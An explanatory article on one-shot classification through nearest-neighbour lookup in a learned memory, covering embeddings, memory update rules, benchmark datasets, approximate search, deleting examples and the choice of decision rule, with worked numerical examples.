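# One-shot classification by nearest-neighbour lookup in a learned memory, and what it shows about generalising from a single example

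## One-shot classification and the nearest-neighbour approach

One-shot classification is the task of assigning a new input to one of several classes when only one labelled example of each class is available. The inputs are usually images, but sometimes sentences. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a child who learns what a giraffe is from one picture in a book. The best neural networks at the time needed hundreds or thousands of pictures. The nearest-neighbour approach is to keep the labelled examples, find the one most similar to the new input, and copy its label.

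In the systems described here a neural network does the work of making inputs comparable. It turns each input into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. That vector is the input's *embedding*, and by extension the word also means the network that produces it. The *memory* is a list of pairs, each made of a key (the embedding of a labelled example) and a value (its label). One such pair is a *stored example*. The new input is the *query*. The system embeds the query with the same network, compares the result with every key, and returns the value that belongs to the closest one. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If f is the network, q the query, and x₁, x₂, ... the examples with labels y₁, y₂, ..., then

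predicted label = yⱼ, where j is the i for which cos(f(q), f(xᵢ)) is largest.

Almost all of the method's difficulty lies in f. If f maps drawings of the same letter close together and drawings of other letters further away, one stored drawing of each letter is enough. Otherwise, the lookup returns wrong labels without any sign of error.

*Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) sets out the standard form for tests of such systems. An *N-way k-shot* problem has N candidate classes and k labelled examples of each. Those N × k examples are the *support set*, and one-shot means k = 1. A support set and its queries make up an *episode*. The classes used to train the network are the *training classes*. The classes in a test episode are *new classes*, which were not used in training and which the network first receives as stored examples. Random guessing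 is right 1/N of the time, so chance is 20% in a 5-way problem and 5% in a 20-way problem. An accuracy of 40% is therefore twice chance in the first case and eight times chance in the second.

### A five-way problem from start to finish

Suppose the five new classes are handwritten characters, each from a script that was not in the network's training data, and the system has one drawing of each. The network that Vinyals and colleagues used for such characters shrinks a drawing to 28 × 28 pixels (784 numbers) and converts it to a vector of 64 numbers. The system runs the five drawings through this network and stores the vectors in its memory with the labels 1 to 5.

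A second person then draws character 3, with more slant and a shorter tail. This drawing is the query. The network converts it to a vector of 64 numbers too, and the system computes its cosine similarity to each of the five keys. The similarities might be 0.21, 0.08, 0.83, 0.67 and -0.05 (invented but plausible numbers). The third is the largest, so the answer is 3. Character 4 presumably looks similar to character 3, and a sloppier drawing might have been classified as 4.

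The answer depends only on how the similarities rank. If the five similarities had been 0.11, 0.02, 0.14, 0.09 and -0.20, the system would still have returned 3, although nothing in memory resembled the query much. It would also return one of the five labels for a drawing of a sixth character. Standard tests avoid this problem by assuming that every query belongs to one of the support classes, a setting that *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls "closed-set".

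The five characters in a single episode may happen to be easy to tell apart, so researchers draw many episodes at random and report the share of queries the system classified correctly.

### Slow training and instant storage

Only the last part of this procedure is one-shot. The network first learns many other classes by gradient descent, which measures the network's error on labelled examples and slightly adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce that error, many thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and learning a new class takes one pass of one example through the network and one new entry in the memory.

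Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, described a system in which gradient descent slowly learns a general method for obtaining useful representations, while an external memory rapidly binds new information after a single presentation. To enforce this division, they trained the network on 100,000 episodes of five randomly chosen characters and changed the labels between episodes, so a character with label 2 in one episode might have label 4 in another. The weights therefore could not form a lasting link between a character and its label, but they could learn the routine of storing a character with its label and retrieving the pair later. In test episodes with unfamiliar characters and no further training, the network correctly classified 82.8% of characters on their second appearance, after one labelled example.

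A class stored in memory rather than in the weights can be removed by deleting its entry. Storing new classes this way also avoids the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which further gradient training on a new class changes weights that the old classes depend on and ruins performance on them. However, the memory grows with every example stored.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how much the slow stage contributes. They compared networks trained only on the support set with networks first trained on other classes from the same visual domain. The earlier training raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points across eight datasets and three types of few-shot system. So although a one-shot system receives only one example of the new class, its answer depends heavily on the many examples of other classes it trained on earlier.

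### Omniglot and miniImageNet

Omniglot, one of two image collections that recur throughout this literature, is a set of handwritten characters that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) used to compare people and machines in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They took printed alphabets from the website omniglot.com and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to copy the characters with a mouse or trackpad. The set contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people and stored as black-and-white images of 105 × 105 pixels. The files also record the path of each stroke. Some of the scripts, such as Korean and Greek, are in daily use, while others come from television shows and video games. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026), a paper on the similarity of scripts, counts 35 historically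 attested scripts and 15 fictional or modern ones.

Omniglot reverses the usual arrangement by having many classes with few examples each. Vinyals and colleagues repeat a description of it as the "transpose" of MNIST, an older dataset with thousands of drawings of each of the ten digits.

Researchers have divided Omniglot into training classes and new classes in different ways, and have also built the test problems differently. These choices change the difficulty, so a score means little without knowing which version produced it. The dataset's makers set aside 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, for training and kept the other 20 for testing. In their test, all the candidates in a problem come from one alphabet. Santoro and colleagues, and later Vinyals and colleagues, trained on 1,200 characters and tested on the remaining 423. Both groups also rotated the images by quarter turns; when each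 rotation counts as a separate class, 1,200 characters become 4,800 training classes. Vinyals and colleagues picked the candidates for each problem without regard to alphabet, and most later work followed them. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) objected in *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report on the dataset, that this version is easier because characters from different alphabets tend to differ more than characters from the same one.

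For the harder task of classifying photographs, Vinyals and colleagues built miniImageNet from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Experiments on the full collection needed a lot of computing hardware, and they wanted a dataset that fitted in an ordinary machine's memory. They picked 100 ImageNet classes at random, with 600 colour images of 84 × 84 pixels in each, and used 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. Researchers still use both miniImageNet and Omniglot. Malo, Falcão and Najman (2026) tested a new embedding network on these datasets, among others, in *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*.

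The new classes in both datasets are new only in a limited sense. Every Omniglot class consists of black-and-white pen drawings. As Galan-Cuenca and colleagues point out, miniImageNet includes pairs of similar classes, such as house finch and robin, or meerkat and ferret. A new class may therefore look much like one from training.

### Why raw pixels and ordinary classifiers fall short

Images are passed through a network first because comparing their pixels directly can rate a different shape as more similar than a slightly shifted copy of the same shape. For example, let ink be 1 and blank paper 0, and take a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. A copy shifted one pixel to the right shares no ink with the original, so their cosine similarity is 0. A horizontal line of the same length and width that crosses the original shares one pixel with it, so their similarity is 1/20.

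Pixel matching has some success on handwritten characters because real pen strokes are thick enough to overlap. Vinyals and colleagues measured 41.7% accuracy on 5-way one-shot Omniglot, where chance is 20%. On miniImageNet, where background, lighting and pose all alter the pixels, the figure was 23.0%. Using an embedding doesn't guarantee a large improvement, because the gain depends on which differences between images the network has learned to ignore. In the miniImageNet results of *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* (2026), nearest-neighbour matching scored 27.7% on pixels and 28.8% on embedded images in the same setting.

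In *Learning to Remember Rare Events*, Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2017) isolated this problem with an artificial task. Each input was a string of As and Bs with a seven-digit number somewhere inside it. The system had to copy the As and Bs, which served as padding, but the correct output also depended on the number's entry in a fixed random table. A nearest-neighbour rule that counted mismatched positions got 0.1% of the test strings right. Padding could take up most of a string, so the rule tended to pick a stored string with similar padding. A network with a trained memory got 71.3% right.

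An ordinary image classifier fails for a different reason, which is that its last layer has outputs only for its training classes. These outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, so a classifier with 1,200 outputs, shown a character from a new class, has to divide all of its probability among 1,200 wrong answers. An engineer can add another output, but a single example is very little data for fitting that output's weights. When Vinyals and colleagues adjusted a trained network on the support set alone, they saw "massive overfitting" (a close fit to the few examples given and poor results on others), although the adjustment could still bring small gains with strong safeguards against overfitting.

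The layers below the last one do not have this limitation. Vinyals and colleagues removed the final layer of an ordinary classifier, used the remaining layers to compute embeddings, and matched queries to stored examples by cosine similarity. This method scored 80.0% on the same 5-way Omniglot test, nearly double the result for matching raw pixels, without any training specific to one-shot problems.

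### From nearest-neighbour rules to frozen embeddings

The lookup rule is much older than the networks. Fix and Hodges proposed nearest-neighbour rules in 1951, and in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* Cover and Hart (1967) worked out how far the error of the single-neighbour version can exceed the lowest possible error. Their analysis concerns large samples, not the one-shot case. The choice of distance matters much more when there are few examples, and in 2004 Goldberger, Roweis, Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced a way to learn it. Their method, neighbourhood component analysis, fits a linear transformation of the data that tends to bring points with the same label together. In 2015 Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov replaced the linear transformation with a deep network. Their Siamese network has two copies of one network with shared weights and trains on pairs of images labelled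 "same" or "different". Malo and colleagues call it the first known few-shot method, but the Bayesian models of object categories that Kaiser and colleagues cite date from 2006. Two designs from Google DeepMind followed in 2016, the memory-augmented network of Santoro and colleagues and the Matching Networks of Vinyals and colleagues. Both train on episodes of the same form as the test. A year later Kaiser and colleagues added a memory that persists throughout training instead of starting empty in each episode.

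More recent work has tended to use an embedding that is already trained. A *frozen embedding* comes from a network that is left unchanged after its original training. The best-known examples come from general-purpose image networks such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images without labels. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) uses a small version of DINOv3 derived from a larger network that trained on roughly 1.7 billion web images. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes nearest-neighbour lookup as one of the usual ways to build a classifier from such networks. *DINO-KNN* (2026) applies this lookup to small patches of an image and keeps all the labelled patches in one memory. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests thirteen frozen networks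 on finding the one correct statue among near-identical dwarfs, and a DINOv3 embedding ranks the right statue first for 94.4% of queries.

Reuse on this scale makes it harder to tell training classes from new ones. Anyone can check that an Omniglot test character was absent from training, but a collection of 1.7 billion unlabelled web images has no list of classes to check against.

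## Storing examples and retrieving the nearest one

For a single five-way problem, the memory can be a plain list that the system fills with five keys and discards afterwards. A memory that is used for longer needs rules for which entry to remove when the list is full and whether to give a second example of a known class its own entry. The memory module of Kaiser and colleagues uses rules for both that are simple enough to work through by hand.

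### The memory module as an algorithm

The module consists of three arrays, K, V and A, which hold a key, a value and an age for each slot. The age of a slot is the number of updates since the module last wrote to it. Every key has length 1, and the query q must also have length 1. The dot product of two such vectors equals their cosine similarity, so the nearest key is the one with the largest q · K[i].

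In the simplest form of the system, the label in the retrieved slot is the network's prediction. For images, Kaiser and colleagues used a small network of four convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and two ordinary layers. The last layer's output was the query, with no classifier after it. This was enough to match the more elaborate Matching Networks on Omniglot.

During training the right label v is available, and the module compares two of the 256 keys nearest to the query. K[p] is the nearest key with label v, and K[b] is the nearest key with any other label. If none of the 256 has label v, the module takes any key in memory that does. The loss, which is the error that gradient descent reduces, is

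loss = max(0, q · K[b] − q · K[p] + 0.1).

The loss is zero once the query is more similar to the correct key, K[p], than to the incorrect key, K[b], by at least 0.1, the *margin*. With similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 respectively, the answer is already right but the loss is still 0.05. Gradient descent then changes the weights so that this input lands closer to K[p] and further from K[b].

The module also updates the memory itself, by a rule that involves no gradients:

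- If the nearest key had the right label, the module replaces that key with (q + K[i]) / ‖q + K[i]‖, the average of the key and the query rescaled to length 1.
- If the nearest key had the wrong label, the module writes q and v into the slot with the greatest age and erases what was there.

In both cases the age of the changed slot returns to 0 and all other ages rise by 1. Adding a small random number to each age keeps parallel copies of the network from all choosing the same slot. Because this rule does not change the network's weights, the memory can keep learning after training, as long as someone supplies the right label after each answer.

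### Three slots and three queries

Suppose that keys have two numbers instead of 256, and that the memory has three slots. Slot 1 holds (1, 0) with label A, and slot 2 holds (0, 1) with label B. Slot 3 is empty. The slots' ages are 2, 3 and 9.

| Query | True label | Similarity to keys | Answer | Update | Ages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | A | A 0.800, B 0.600 | A | A's key moves to (0.949, 0.316) | 0, 4, 10 |
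| (0.6, 0.8) | C | A 0.822, B 0.800 | A | Slot 3 receives (0.6, 0.8) with label C | 1, 5, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.866) | C | A 0.748, B 0.866, C 0.993 | C | C's key moves to (0.551, 0.835) | 2, 6, 0 |

The module classifies the query (0.8, 0.6) correctly, and the lead of 0.2 is larger than the margin, so the loss is zero. A's new key is the sum of the query and the old key, (1.8, 0.6), divided by its length, 1.897.

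The query (0.6, 0.8) belongs to a class with no key in memory, so any answer would have been wrong. The module returned A because of the averaging. With A's old key, which had a similarity of only 0.6 to this query, it would have returned B. The update turned A's key about 18 degrees towards B's, which moved the boundary between the two classes from 45 to 54 degrees, just past the query at 53 degrees.

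One stored example of C is then enough for the query (0.5, 0.866), which would otherwise have gone to B.

If an example of a fourth class, D, arrives next and the module gets it wrong, D overwrites B in slot 2, which is now the oldest. B is lost because the module hadn't received an example of it for a while, even though it had made no mistakes with B.

### What overwriting and averaging cost

Rare classes are the most exposed to overwriting, which is a problem for a module meant to remember rare events. Shankar and Sarawagi (2017) made this criticism in *Labeled Memory Networks for Online Model Adaptation* and proposed a memory organised by label. When their system adds an example, it replaces the least useful entry of the same class. It skips examples it already classifies correctly by a comfortable margin. On one-shot problems with about 4,000 candidate characters, the module of Kaiser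 and colleagues scored 48.2% and theirs 52.6% with room for two entries per class. With room for five, the scores were 52.7% and 54.3%. The gap shrinks with more room, as expected if overwriting caused it, though the designs also differ in other ways.

Shankar and Sarawagi also object that the older module stores every event, common or rare. This objection seems too harsh, because after a correct answer the module adjusts an existing key instead of using a new slot. *Adaptive Posterior Learning* (2019) describes a memory that stores examples based on how unexpected they are given the network's predictions, and reports top accuracy with less storage than comparable systems.

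Averaging saves space but loses detail. Each update gives the latest query about half the weight in the key, so after four correct answers the original example makes up roughly a sixteenth of it. The key therefore mostly reflects the last few examples and can drift if they are unusual.

Recent work on frozen embeddings shows that a cruder form of averaging can greatly reduce accuracy. *DINO-KNN* labels every patch of an image using a few annotated reference images. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. With five reference images, copying the label of the nearest stored patch scored 47.0. Replacing the stored patches with one average per class, a *prototype*, cut the score to 21.4. Each reference image supplies 4,096 patches, and the average for a varied class may not resemble any of its patches.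 Kaiser and colleagues' rule is milder because it averages only after a correct answer. An unusual example tends to produce a wrong answer first, so it gets its own key.

This memory also persists while the network is still training, so its keys can become outdated. A key written 10,000 steps ago came from older weights, and the current network might embed the same image somewhere else. Averaging refreshes the keys that match queries often, and overwriting eventually removes those that rarely do, but neither re-embeds the original images. A frozen embedding avoids this problem, and Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025) give that as their most important reason for using one in *Memory-Modular Classification*.

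### Remembering a random table and translating rare words

The artificial task with numbers hidden among As and Bs tested this module. The numbers are in base 4, and the random table has about 16,000 entries. The training set has 40,000 strings, so each entry appears 2.5 times on average. Because the table is random, the entries have to be remembered rather than worked out from a pattern.

The network that got 71.3% of test strings right with the memory got 12.2% without it. Counting mismatched positions (the Hamming distance) got 0.1%. When Kaiser and colleagues added the memory to a second type of network, its score rose from 0.9% to 35.2%. Without the memory, this second network could reproduce its entire training set but failed on nearly all test strings.

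The Hamming rule and this second network both had the training answers available, so storage alone was not the obstacle. The systems with a memory did better because training shaped their queries to depend on the digits and not the padding. If the training strings sampled the table evenly, about 8% of entries never appeared in them, which would put the best achievable score near 92%. The task measures recall of rare facts in new surroundings and doesn't involve classes that first appear after training, so it is only indirect evidence about one-shot classification.

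To test the module on real data, Kaiser and colleagues added it to Google's English-to-German translation network. At each output word, the network used one of its internal vectors as the query, and the values were German words or word pieces. A final layer combined the retrieved value with the network's other signals to produce the output.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its word sequences match a human reference. On the odd-numbered lines of a standard test set, the network scored 23.17 without the memory module and 23.16 with it. After the even-numbered lines and their correct translations were passed through the memory, with the weights fixed, the score on the odd lines rose to 23.60.

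With the weights fixed, the gain of 0.44 has to come from the memory. The gain is small, even though conditions were favourable because neighbouring lines come from the same paragraphs and share names and phrases. Each line also went through the memory three times, so this was not strictly learning from one presentation. When the researchers put the whole test set into the memory, answers included, the BLEU score on the full set rose from 23.29 to 31.11. That is a large jump but still far from a perfect match, so the network often failed to output a correct answer that was in its memory. The researchers also report that the network with memory gives the German spelling "Dostojewski" where the ordinary one leaves "Dostoevsky" unchanged. They regarded the BLEU comparison as a temporary solution until better measures of one-shot learning existed.

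Later translation systems obtained larger gains by building the memory after training. In *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020) gave a trained translation model access to up to billions of stored examples. This added 1.5 BLEU for German to English. The average gain was 9.2 BLEU when the memory held texts from a field unfamiliar to the model, such as one with its own technical vocabulary. These memories are far larger than half a test set, so the gains are weak evidence of how much one example contributes. The method remains in use. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes building such a memory in a single pass over the training examples, with much less computation than training on them.

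### Exact and approximate search

Exact search compares the query with every key. In practice this means multiplying a matrix of queries by the matrix of keys and picking the largest results. The work grows in proportion to the number of keys, but graphics processors do this very quickly, and Kaiser and colleagues found that exact search did not slow their system down with up to half a million slots.

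For larger memories they describe *locality-sensitive hashing*, which gives similar vectors similar short codes. The system draws random directions h₁, h₂, ... once and keeps them. Bit i of a vector's code is 1 if its dot product with hᵢ is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two vectors differ in bit i only if the boundary perpendicular to hᵢ falls between them, which happens with probability θ/180 for vectors θ degrees apart. In the three-slot example, the last query is 7 degrees from C's key and 42 degrees from A's. With 16-bit codes, its code would differ from C's in 0.6 bits on average and from A's in 3.7. The system then compares the query only with keys whose codes are close to the query's, which skips most of the memory but may miss the true nearest key.

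*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) sorts approximate search methods into four families, based on trees, hashing, compressed vectors and graphs. Trees often become slower than exact search beyond about ten dimensions, which rules them out for most embeddings. Graph methods, which tend to perform best, link each entry to some of its near neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the query.

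Changing the contents of a graph is harder than searching it. Xiao and colleagues studied HNSW, a widely used graph method, by repeatedly deleting a random 5% of the entries and putting them back. Deleting an entry can remove the only link to another entry, which searches then can't reach even though it is still in the memory. After about 3,000 rounds, 3% to 4% of entries were unreachable, and the share of true neighbours that searches found had fallen by about 3%. More thorough search settings did not help. They propose a better repair procedure and a second index for the unreachable entries.

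A one-shot memory has only one entry per class, so if an entry is unreachable, the system can no longer predict that class. Such losses would have little effect in a memory with a thousand examples per class.

### Adding classes to a visual memory

The rules for averaging and overwriting exist because space is limited. A system with ample storage and a frozen embedding can keep every example unchanged. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, did this with the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, using DINOv2 as the embedding. They then added photographs of 64 more classes from NINCO, a dataset designed not to overlap with ImageNet. With all 1,064 classes as candidates, the label of the nearest photograph was correct for 86.4% of queries from the added classes. Accuracy on the original classes stayed at 81.1%.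 Combining the votes of several neighbours raised both figures slightly.

The 64 classes had several photographs each, so this result is evidence about how easily classes can be added, not about learning them from one example. The same researchers also tested a memory with one photograph for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the largest version of DINOv2 they used, classification was 59% accurate, where chance is 0.1%. However, they describe ImageNet as familiar to DINOv2, so its classes were new to the memory but not to the embedding.

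In an experiment with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species, they stored 50 photographs of every species except one, then queried the memory with photographs of the missing species. The system still identified the correct genus in 35.2% of cases, because the nearest stored photographs showed close relatives. Adding five to ten photographs of the missing species substantially improved accuracy at the species level.

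Kang and colleagues trained a small add-on to a frozen image-and-text network on 600 ImageNet classes, then emptied the memory of those classes and filled it with web images and Wikipedia text about 200 others. Accuracy on the 200 classes was 83.0%, against 75.6% for a version that retrieved nothing. Replacing the web images with carefully labelled photographs raised accuracy only to 84.7%, so some wrong labels in the memory did little harm. The method depends heavily on the pretrained network. When they trained the whole system from scratch, accuracy was 2.4%. The frozen network had learned from 400 million captioned web images, which they say probably include the test categories.

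The memory can be edited freely, but it is less accurate than a trained classifier. On the same DINOv2 embedding, Geirhos and colleagues got 83.6% from their memory with its best voting rule, while an ordinary classifier trained on all of ImageNet reaches 86.3%.

A memory mostly compares well with a trained classifier in the computing resources it needs. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) needed 4 days of graphics-processor time to train a classifier for ImageNet and 1.5 hours to embed the same images for a memory. The memory took up about 1,000 times as much space, though still only 2 gigabytes, and answered about half as fast, at least in their unoptimised code.

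### Deleting examples

After a photograph's entry is deleted from such a memory, no later answer can copy its label. This is useful when a patient withdraws consent or a photograph turns out to be illegal, because removing one image's influence from trained weights is difficult. Deletion works only if each entry corresponds to one example. In the module of Kaiser and colleagues, a key that has been averaged several times combines several examples, and one of them cannot be removed unless the others were kept.

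Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that deletion is also incomplete if the photograph helped to train the embedding. They suggest training the embedding on safe public images and putting anything sensitive only in the memory.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an embedding without any real photographs, using abstract shapes and textures generated by short computer programs. The only real images were therefore in the memory, where they could be deleted. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 37.9%, compared with 47.3% for the same kind of network trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and 68.9% for one trained on ImageNet itself. On a dataset of flower species, the embedding trained without photographs scored 75.2% and the Places network 59.5%. The errors followed a pattern in which an embedding that was never trained on images of a dial, for example, gives the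 dial's hand and face unrelated vectors, so it retrieves images that have similar colours and shapes but belong to another class.

The researchers also found that fewer than 0.6% of the stored images changed any prediction on the test set when removed individually. They present this as a form of privacy guarantee, but it covers only the test images. Deleting a photograph could still change the answer for a new query that closely resembles it.

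Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, tried to keep the accuracy of training on real images while allowing deletion. Their network learns a separate vector for each training image and stores it in a memory outside the weights. During training they randomly hide either the image or its vector, so that the network cannot rely on only one of them. To forget an image, they delete its vector and its key. Across several datasets this worked better than methods that adjust the weights after training. The weights were still trained on the deleted image and may retain traces of it. Laguna and colleagues call the separation between memory and weights an inductive bias (a tendency the design encourages), not a formal guarantee. They tested it with attacks designed to infer whether an image was in the training set.

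### Tracing decisions to stored examples

A lookup also records which examples produced each answer. Geirhos and colleagues used these records to find unreliable entries. They classified every ImageNet training photograph with the rest of the training set as the memory, and counted how often each stored photograph contributed to a wrong answer. Removing the 26,257 photographs that had each contributed to at least 128 errors raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%. Keeping every photograph but giving the unreliable ones less weight raised it to 84.1%. The gains are small, but the procedure needed no retraining. Measuring the same thing for an ordinary network would mean retraining it 1.28 million times, leaving out a different photograph each time.

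Some of the errors they traced look more like labelling problems. One photograph was labelled "teddy bear", and the system answered with a type of fence. The nearest stored photographs were a sensible match, which suggests that the picture contained both objects but was labelled with only one. The record identifies the photographs behind the answer, but not which of their features the embedding matched.

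## Turning distances into a predicted class

The simplest rule is to copy the label of the nearest stored example, but the two best-known few-shot systems use other rules. Matching Networks combines the labels of all the stored examples, giving closer ones more weight. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) instead compares the query with one prototype per class.

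### Three decision rules

Let z be the embedding of the query, z₁, z₂, ... the keys in memory, and d a distance between vectors.

- Nearest example: the system returns the label of the key with the smallest d(z, zᵢ).
- Weighted vote: key zᵢ gets the weight exp(−d(z, zᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(z, zⱼ)), where the sum runs over all keys. The probability of a class is the total weight of its keys.
- Nearest prototype: the system averages the keys of each class c into a prototype p_c. The probability of class c is exp(−d(z, p_c)) / Σ exp(−d(z, p_c′)), where the sum runs over all classes c′.

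The fraction in both the vote and the prototype rule is a *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Matching Networks use cosine similarity in place of −d, and Snell and colleagues mainly use squared Euclidean distance for d.

If each class has only one stored example, the average of its keys is that one key, and its total weight is that key's weight. The vote and the prototype rule then give the same probabilities. Since exp(−d) shrinks as d grows, the most probable class is the one with the nearest example, so all three rules choose the same class if they use the same distance. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020) make the same point in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*.

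The probabilities are still useful in one-shot work because they make training possible. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The identity of the nearest key is unsuitable because most small adjustments to the weights leave it unchanged. The probability of the correct class changes a little with every adjustment, and Vinyals and colleagues trained their network to maximise the logarithm of this probability over many episodes.

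### A case where the rules disagree

With two stored examples per class, the rules can give different answers even in one dimension. Suppose class A has keys at 1 and 7, class B has keys at −0.5 and −1.5, and the query is at 0.4.

| Rule | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest example | 0.6 | 0.9 | A |
| Distance to prototype | 3.6 | 1.4 | B |
| Vote with weights exp(−d²) | 0.698 | 0.472 | A |
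| Vote with weights exp(−d²/4) | 0.914 | 1.222 | B |

(The votes are totals before division, so they do not add up to 1.)

The key at 7 pulls A's prototype to 4, far from the query. B's prototype is at −1, so the class boundary lies halfway between the prototypes, at 1.5. Even A's stored example at 1 is on B's side. In the vote with exp(−d²), B's more distant key adds only 0.027 to B's total, and A wins because it has the closest key. Dividing the squared distances by 4 raises that contribution to 0.406, and B wins because it has two keys fairly near the query while A has one.

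The example doesn't show which answer is right. If the key at 7 is mislabelled or very unusual, the prototype rule should not give it half the weight. If class A really is that spread out, a query at 0.4 could belong to either class.

Laenen and Bertinetto compared the rules on photographs, with five stored examples per class and five candidate classes. On miniImageNet, the nearest prototype was right 78.3% of the time, the weighted vote 77.2%, and a plain majority among the nearest few keys 73.5%. The order was the same on CIFAR-FS, a set of smaller photographs, with 85.1%, 83.3% and 80.9%. It is somewhat surprising that the prototype beat the weighted vote, because they had trained the embedding with a loss that closely resembles the vote. They suspect that the vote's weights are unreliable on new classes. One stray key that lands near the query can receive most of the weight, but it counts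 for only a fifth of a prototype averaged from five keys.

Prototypes do worse when a single average cannot represent a class, as in the patch-labelling test of *DINO-KNN*.

### Context-dependent embeddings in Matching Networks

For small images, the network in Matching Networks is a stack of four identical blocks. Each block scans its input for local patterns with 64 filters and then halves the width and height, so a 28 × 28 drawing shrinks to 14, 7, 3 and finally 1 pixel across, leaving 64 numbers. In the basic version, a drawing's embedding does not depend on the other drawings in the support set, which Vinyals and colleagues call "myopic". If two stored examples are very close together, it might help to embed them in a way that brings out their differences.

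They therefore added a version with *full context embeddings*. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time while carrying a state forward, runs through the support set in both directions. The key for each example is the sum of its ordinary embedding and the LSTM's two states at its position, so it depends on every other stored example.

A different LSTM adjusts the query in a fixed number of steps. At each step it does the following:

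1. It takes the query's ordinary embedding as input, together with its own previous state and the output of the previous step's lookup.
2. It adds the ordinary embedding to its new state, so that the original information is never lost.
3. It takes the dot product of the result with every key, turns these products into weights with a softmax, and computes the weighted average of the keys. This average is the lookup output for the next step.

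The result of the last step replaces the query's embedding in the vote. The network can learn to give some keys almost no weight in these steps.

On Omniglot this made no difference. On miniImageNet it raised 5-way one-shot accuracy from 41.2% to 44.2%. Snell and colleagues list results that Ravi and Larochelle obtained with a different division of the classes, in which one-shot accuracy rose only from 43.40% to 43.56%, while accuracy with five examples per class rose from 51.1% to 55.3%.

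Context should help most when the candidates resemble each other. Vinyals and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by training on everything except dogs, then using five dog breeds as the candidates. The version with context scored 58.8%, slightly below the 59.8% from plain matching on an ordinary classifier's embeddings. They attribute this to having picked the classes in each training episode at random, so that similar classes seldom appeared together.

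Snell and colleagues object that the method also imposes an arbitrary order on the support set, since shuffling the five examples changes the keys. Without any context, Snell and colleagues reached a higher accuracy, 49.4%, on the same miniImageNet split that Ravi and Larochelle used.

### Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and temperature

For two vectors a and b of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank all keys identically and give the same one-shot answer. They can disagree when lengths vary. For a query at (2, 1), a key at (6, 3) points in the same direction and has cosine similarity 1, while a key at (1, 2) has 0.8. Their Euclidean distances from the query are about 4.5 and 1.4, so the nearest key is (6, 3) by cosine similarity but (1, 2) by Euclidean distance.

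Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance gave much better results than cosine similarity, both for Matching Networks and for their own method. They explain this by pointing out that the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared Euclidean distance to them, a property cosine similarity lacks. This explanation cannot account for an advantage in the one-shot case, where each class has only one example and there is nothing to average.

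Another possible reason is that a softmax over plain cosine similarities can never give the correct class a probability close to 1. At best, the query has a similarity of 1 to the correct key and −1 to all the others. The correct class then gets a probability of e / (e + 4/e) = 0.65 in a 5-way problem and e / (e + 19/e) = 0.28 in a 20-way problem. If the other keys are at right angles to the query, with similarity 0, these probabilities drop to 0.40 and 0.13.

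The ceiling does not affect the ranking, but it distorts training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. A 5-way query with similarity 1 to the correct key and 0 to the rest is a very clear match, yet its loss is 0.90. A query that the system gets wrong, with similarity 0.4 to the correct key, 0.6 to one other and 0 to the rest, has a loss of 1.44. Much of the training therefore goes towards queries that need no improvement. Multiplying all similarities by 10 before the softmax changes the two losses to 0.0002 and 2.13, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the misclassified query.

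The scale factor is the inverse of a *temperature*, a number by which the system divides distances or similarities before taking exponentials. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) weights the votes of the nearest keys by exp(−d/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more even. For the five similarities in the earlier character problem (0.21, 0.08, 0.83, 0.67 and −0.05), the third character is the answer whether the temperature is 1, which gives it a probability of 31%, or 0.1, which gives it 83%.

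With several examples per class, the temperature can change the answer, as the two votes in the previous example's table show. When the temperature is near zero, the closest key has almost all the weight, so the vote becomes the nearest-example rule. At high temperatures the weights are almost equal, and if the classes have equally many keys, the class with the smallest average distance wins.

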